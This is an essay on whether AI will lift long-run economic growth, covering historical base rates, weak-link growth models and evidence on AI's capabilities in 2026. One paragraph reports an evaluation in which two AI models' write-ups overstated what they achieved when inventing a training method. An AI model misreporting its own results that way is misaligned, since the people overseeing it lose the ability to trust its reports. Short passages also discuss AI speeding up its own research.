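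Moving from a one in nine chance that AI will raise long-run growth (odds of 1 to 8) to a 35% chance (odds of about 1 to 1.9) takes evidence that is about four times as likely if AI will raise growth as if it won't. Starting from one in five, evidence that is about twice as likely is enough. The evidence would have to be something about AI that electricity and the computer lacked. Rapid adoption doesn't qualify, because the internet spread almost as fast and growth stayed at 2%.

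## Testing whether AI belongs among the earlier technologies

A base rate applies to a new case only if the new case shares the causes of the old results. For example, the rate at which people crash cars at night is a poor guide to driverless cars, because tired drivers cause many of those crashes and computers don't get tired. American growth stayed at about 2% a year while electricity and then computers spread. One explanation is that each technology took over some tasks and left people to do the others, including nearly all of the research. That record is a good guide to AI if AI does the same, but a much worse one if AI can also do most of the remaining tasks.

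### Evidence on the three criteria

Generative AI has spread widely but unevenly. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of job advertisements in the American information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. Across all sectors, the figure was 7%.

Improvement is easy to show. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a calculation fell by a factor of nearly 60. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

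There is less evidence of inventions by users. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as one, because people had previously needed some programming or a special website to use OpenAI's models. They also count coding assistants, agents that handle medical paperwork, and kits that connect AI to robots. Most of these come from technology companies, and they are more like improvements to the electric motor than the rearrangement of factories around it. Baily and colleagues say it is still unclear whether ordinary firms will reorganise around AI. Earlier kinds of AI spread mainly in firms that had been digital from the start.

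### Tools that speed up research

Baily and colleagues also argue that generative AI is an invention of a method of invention, meaning a technology that makes research more productive. Their standard example is the microscope. Such a technology can raise growth for longer than a light bulb can, because it speeds up other inventions.

Suppose research adds 1% a year to output per hour. A tool that makes researchers 50% more productive would raise that to 1.5%, and after twenty years output per hour would be about 10% higher than without it. The faster growth might not last, though. If research productivity halves every 13 years, as one estimate suggests, and a tool doubles it once, discovery would be back to its old pace after 13 years. A tool that keeps improving could delay this for much longer.

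Generative AI could help research in four ways:

- **Observation:** it can fill in blurred or missing parts of an image, such as a picture of a distant galaxy.
- **Analysis:** it can measure the attitudes expressed in huge collections of text.
- **Communication:** it can draft literature reviews and grant applications, though checking the drafts may use up the time saved.
- **Organisation:** simulated copies of equipment or patients could let smaller institutions do work that now needs large ones.

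The evidence that this is already happening is weaker. American patents related to AI rose by about 50% after 2018 and have stayed at that level since 2019. That rise came years before ChatGPT, and a patent on AI doesn't show that AI helped anyone make the invention. Scientists make up a much larger share of the users of Anthropic's Claude than of the workforce. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors. These figures show that researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover as a result.

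Baily and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive" and list several reasons for caution. One is that computers and machine learning have already contributed to the growth trend, so generative AI has to match their contribution just to keep growth at its current rate. In a shorter paper, *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) expect a sustained gain in productivity, but only after a long wait.

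Computers and the internet, like AI, are inventions of a method of invention, so this trait alone doesn't set AI apart. Engineers have designed chips on computers for decades, and the internet lets scientists share papers and data in seconds, yet long-run growth didn't rise. To differ from these earlier technologies, AI would have to do a much larger share of research than they did.

### AI as normal technology

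The best-known case that AI will follow the earlier pattern is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will arrive over decades and that people will have time to shape them. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

They divide the route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers give a model a new ability, a company builds a product around it, individuals learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

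In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI systems could not remove these limits by improving their own design, because the limits lie outside them. A hospital that needs a regulator's approval still needs it however capable the software is. They also write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI advances quickly. Capability tests alone therefore can't settle the question. Data on how firms use AI are more relevant, and so far they fit the argument, since AI assists with only 6.3% of American work hours.

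The argument is weaker where a company can sell the finished work instead of a tool. Suppose an AI company sold completed tax returns to the public. It would still need to satisfy the tax authorities, but it would not have to wait for accountants to learn software or for accounting firms to reorganise. If AI agents can do whole jobs, some of the limits on how fast AI spreads will apply to fewer and fewer firms.

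The speed limits also offer little protection from deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Jones similarly argues that when an economy depends on many linked tasks, improving one link helps only a little, but breaking one can do great damage. The risks of AI may therefore arrive before most of the benefits.

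Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The task formula he uses is a reasonable way to estimate what the AI of 2024 would add if firms adopted it. But the formula has no term for faster research, so it leaves out the effect most likely to distinguish AI from earlier technologies.

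### How weak links limit growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains how AI could become extremely good at many things without making the economy grow much faster. Weak links, the necessary tasks that improve slowly, would limit the gain from improving other tasks.

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which software takes two. If software became infinitely fast, the job would still take 98 minutes, so a worker could do only about 2% more jobs in a day. Software is about 2% of American national product, so by the same reasoning unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer.

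The general formula is:

Output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to the tasks whose output becomes unlimited. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. The 100-minute job corresponds to a σ of 0.5. If σ is 1 or above, there are no weak links, and unlimited output of a single task would make total output infinite.

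The table shows how many times larger the economy would become.

| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which implies that perfectly automating all work that can be done remotely on a computer would raise output by about 19% (18% in the paper's rounding). With a σ of 0.75, it would more than triple output. The choice of σ therefore matters more than whether AI can do cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily machines as a whole can replace labour. This is a slightly different quantity, but it suggests 0.75 is too high.

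The software example makes existing software unlimited but doesn't let software take over new tasks, which is how machines produced most of their past gains. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs, so productivity at a task grew faster once machines took it over. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have occurred.

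These historical figures are shaky. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each year, a step they call "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts also rely on ChatGPT's estimates, although the basic argument about weak links doesn't.

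### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti model a future in which machines can take over research tasks as well as production. More automation then leads to more ideas, which improve the machines and allow further automation. They simulate one path in which automation continues at its historical pace and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones presented newer figures in a talk in May 2026.

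| | March 2026 paper | May 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation continues as before** | | |
| Annual growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income per person in 2060, relative to the old trend | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| **All machines improve like computers** | | |
| Annual growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Annual growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The slow path would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth for decades. On the fast path, income becomes infinite by about 2060 in the March version, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means only that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it.

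The dates on the fast path are already too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year and the American economy has grown much more slowly since. The large revision to the 2040 figure within five weeks is another reason not to rely on any one number.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi):

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people's own work + 1.43 × automation rate) / growth of total output

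The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year. On the historical path, this rate is 1.7%, people improve by 0.5% a year, and total output grows by 3% a year. These figures put Φ just under 1. At an automation rate of 4%, as in computing, Φ is about 2. When Φ is above 1, the feedback from ideas to automation is strong enough for growth to keep accelerating.

An automation rate of about 1.75% would reach the threshold. The model therefore gives little reason to think that explosive growth is impossible, but it suggests that the explosion would be slow, taking about forty years even with a Φ of 2. Jones told the audience in May that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

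### The case for a break

Growth could speed up much more if AI and robots could do every task. A rich country today can build as many machines as it can afford, but it can't quickly produce more workers to use them, and a second laptop is worth much less to an office worker than the first. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, the country could build machines to do the work as well as the tools they use, and the number of people would no longer limit growth. Tom Davidson made this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed it in 2023.

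Some of Jones and Tonetti's assumptions show how growth could accelerate. Under these assumptions, a country invests 20% of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and it has $2.50 of machines for every dollar of output. Investment then adds 8% to the stock of machines each year, so after wear the stock grows by 3%. If research doubles what each machine can produce, the same 20% of output adds 16%, and the stock grows by 11%. After another doubling, it grows by 27%. In an economy that no longer needed workers, output would grow at least as fast as the machines, and some of the extra machines could do more research.

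Earlier technologies couldn't start this process because they needed people, such as lorry drivers and computer operators, so the number of workers still limited what the economy could produce. Erdil and Besiroglu considered objections to explosive growth, such as regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They concluded that it was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

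### Whether AI can do the remaining tasks

The two camps disagree mainly about how much weak links matter. A task is a weak link only while machines are bad at it, so weak links matter less as AI can do more tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because they expect automation to come earlier than even the fast path assumes. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

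Jones and Tonetti reply that the last tasks may be very hard to automate, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Driverless cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they raced across the desert in 2005. Because radiologists do more than read scans, there are more of them now, at higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them.

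The remaining tasks also become a larger share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. If 95% of today's tasks became free, people would spend all their money on the other 5%. Growth would then depend on how fast those tasks improved. In the model, they improve by only 0.5% a year if people always have to do them.

This is a good argument for delay but a weaker one for a permanent limit. If electricians became the main bottleneck in the economy, their pay would soar, and so would the reward for building a robot that could do their work. Some tasks, such as playing professional football, might remain human because people prefer it that way, but a shortage of footballers wouldn't limit the production of steel or medicine. If tasks like these were a country's only bottlenecks, it might report slow growth and still have as much as it wanted of almost everything else.

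### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025, the limit was about an hour on mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks by November 2026, and that the limit was doubling about every 3.6 months.

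AI progresses more slowly on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is hard to do for choosing a research question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures from 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

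Mathematics shows how much AI can do when its work can be checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. A computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

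These results go well beyond the time savings on routine work that most earlier research tools offered. It is less clear how much the agents achieved alone. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A proof also doesn't raise output until someone finds a use for it, which may involve slow steps such as work in laboratories and factories.

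The evidence is mixed for AI research, the field that matters most for a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

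Yet AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR studied the company in October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

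The two findings are compatible, because AI can help a team a great deal without being able to replace it. Removing half of the minutes from the 100-minute job doubles its speed. Similarly, research could go twice as fast if AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the rest, including deciding what to try. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over more than 90% of the work. The Epoch AI test suggests that people still had to invent new methods themselves, at least with the models tested.

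Similarly, Davidson (2026) thinks, in *Updates from METR report*, that the doubling shows a shortage of computing power for experiments does not yet cancel the benefit of extra AI labour. But the shortage could still do so later, so an explosion in AI capabilities is "far from inevitable". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow as companies add more agents, with more work wasted and repeated, so that progress looks more linear than exponential.

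This evidence should raise our estimate of the chance that AI lifts long-run growth, because neither electricity nor the computer could prove a famous theorem or do a large part of the work of improving itself. But we would also expect some of this evidence if AI were simply a better computer. It is perhaps two or three times as likely if AI will raise growth as if it won't, which would move the chance from one in nine (11%) to between 20% and 27%. Reliable results on tasks that need judgement, or robots that can do most physical work, would justify a much larger increase.

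### Which differences would break the analogy

AI could be faster or more widely used than the earlier technologies and still have the same effect on growth, if the tasks that limit output still required people. A difference between AI and those technologies invalidates the analogy only if it removes the need for people in those tasks. The last column gives the condition under which each feature would do this.

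| Feature | Microprocessor | Internet | Smartphone | Cloud computing | AI in late 2026 | Would the difference break the analogy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Nearly every industry | Nearly every industry | Most people, but less vital to production | Most industries, with owned servers as a substitute | Most occupations, but few tasks within each | Only if AI could do nearly all tasks, including physical ones |
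| Improvement | Very fast for fifty years | Fast | Fast, mostly through chips and networks | Steady | Very fast where answers can be checked | No, because fast improvement in chips left the growth trend unchanged |
| Need for complements | Software and redesigned products | New processes and skilled staff | Apps and mobile networks | Software and network connections | Reorganised firms, and people for the remaining tasks | Yes, if AI could supply most of the complements itself |
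| Effect on research | Faster calculation and simulation | Easier sharing of papers and data | Small | Cheaper access to computing | Proofs, code and experiments, but weak at judgement | Yes, if AI could do nearly all research, including choosing what to study |
| Ability to act without a user | Follows a program | Carries data between users | Runs apps for its owner | Runs customers' programs | Agents can pursue a goal for hours or days | Yes, if agents could do whole jobs without supervision |
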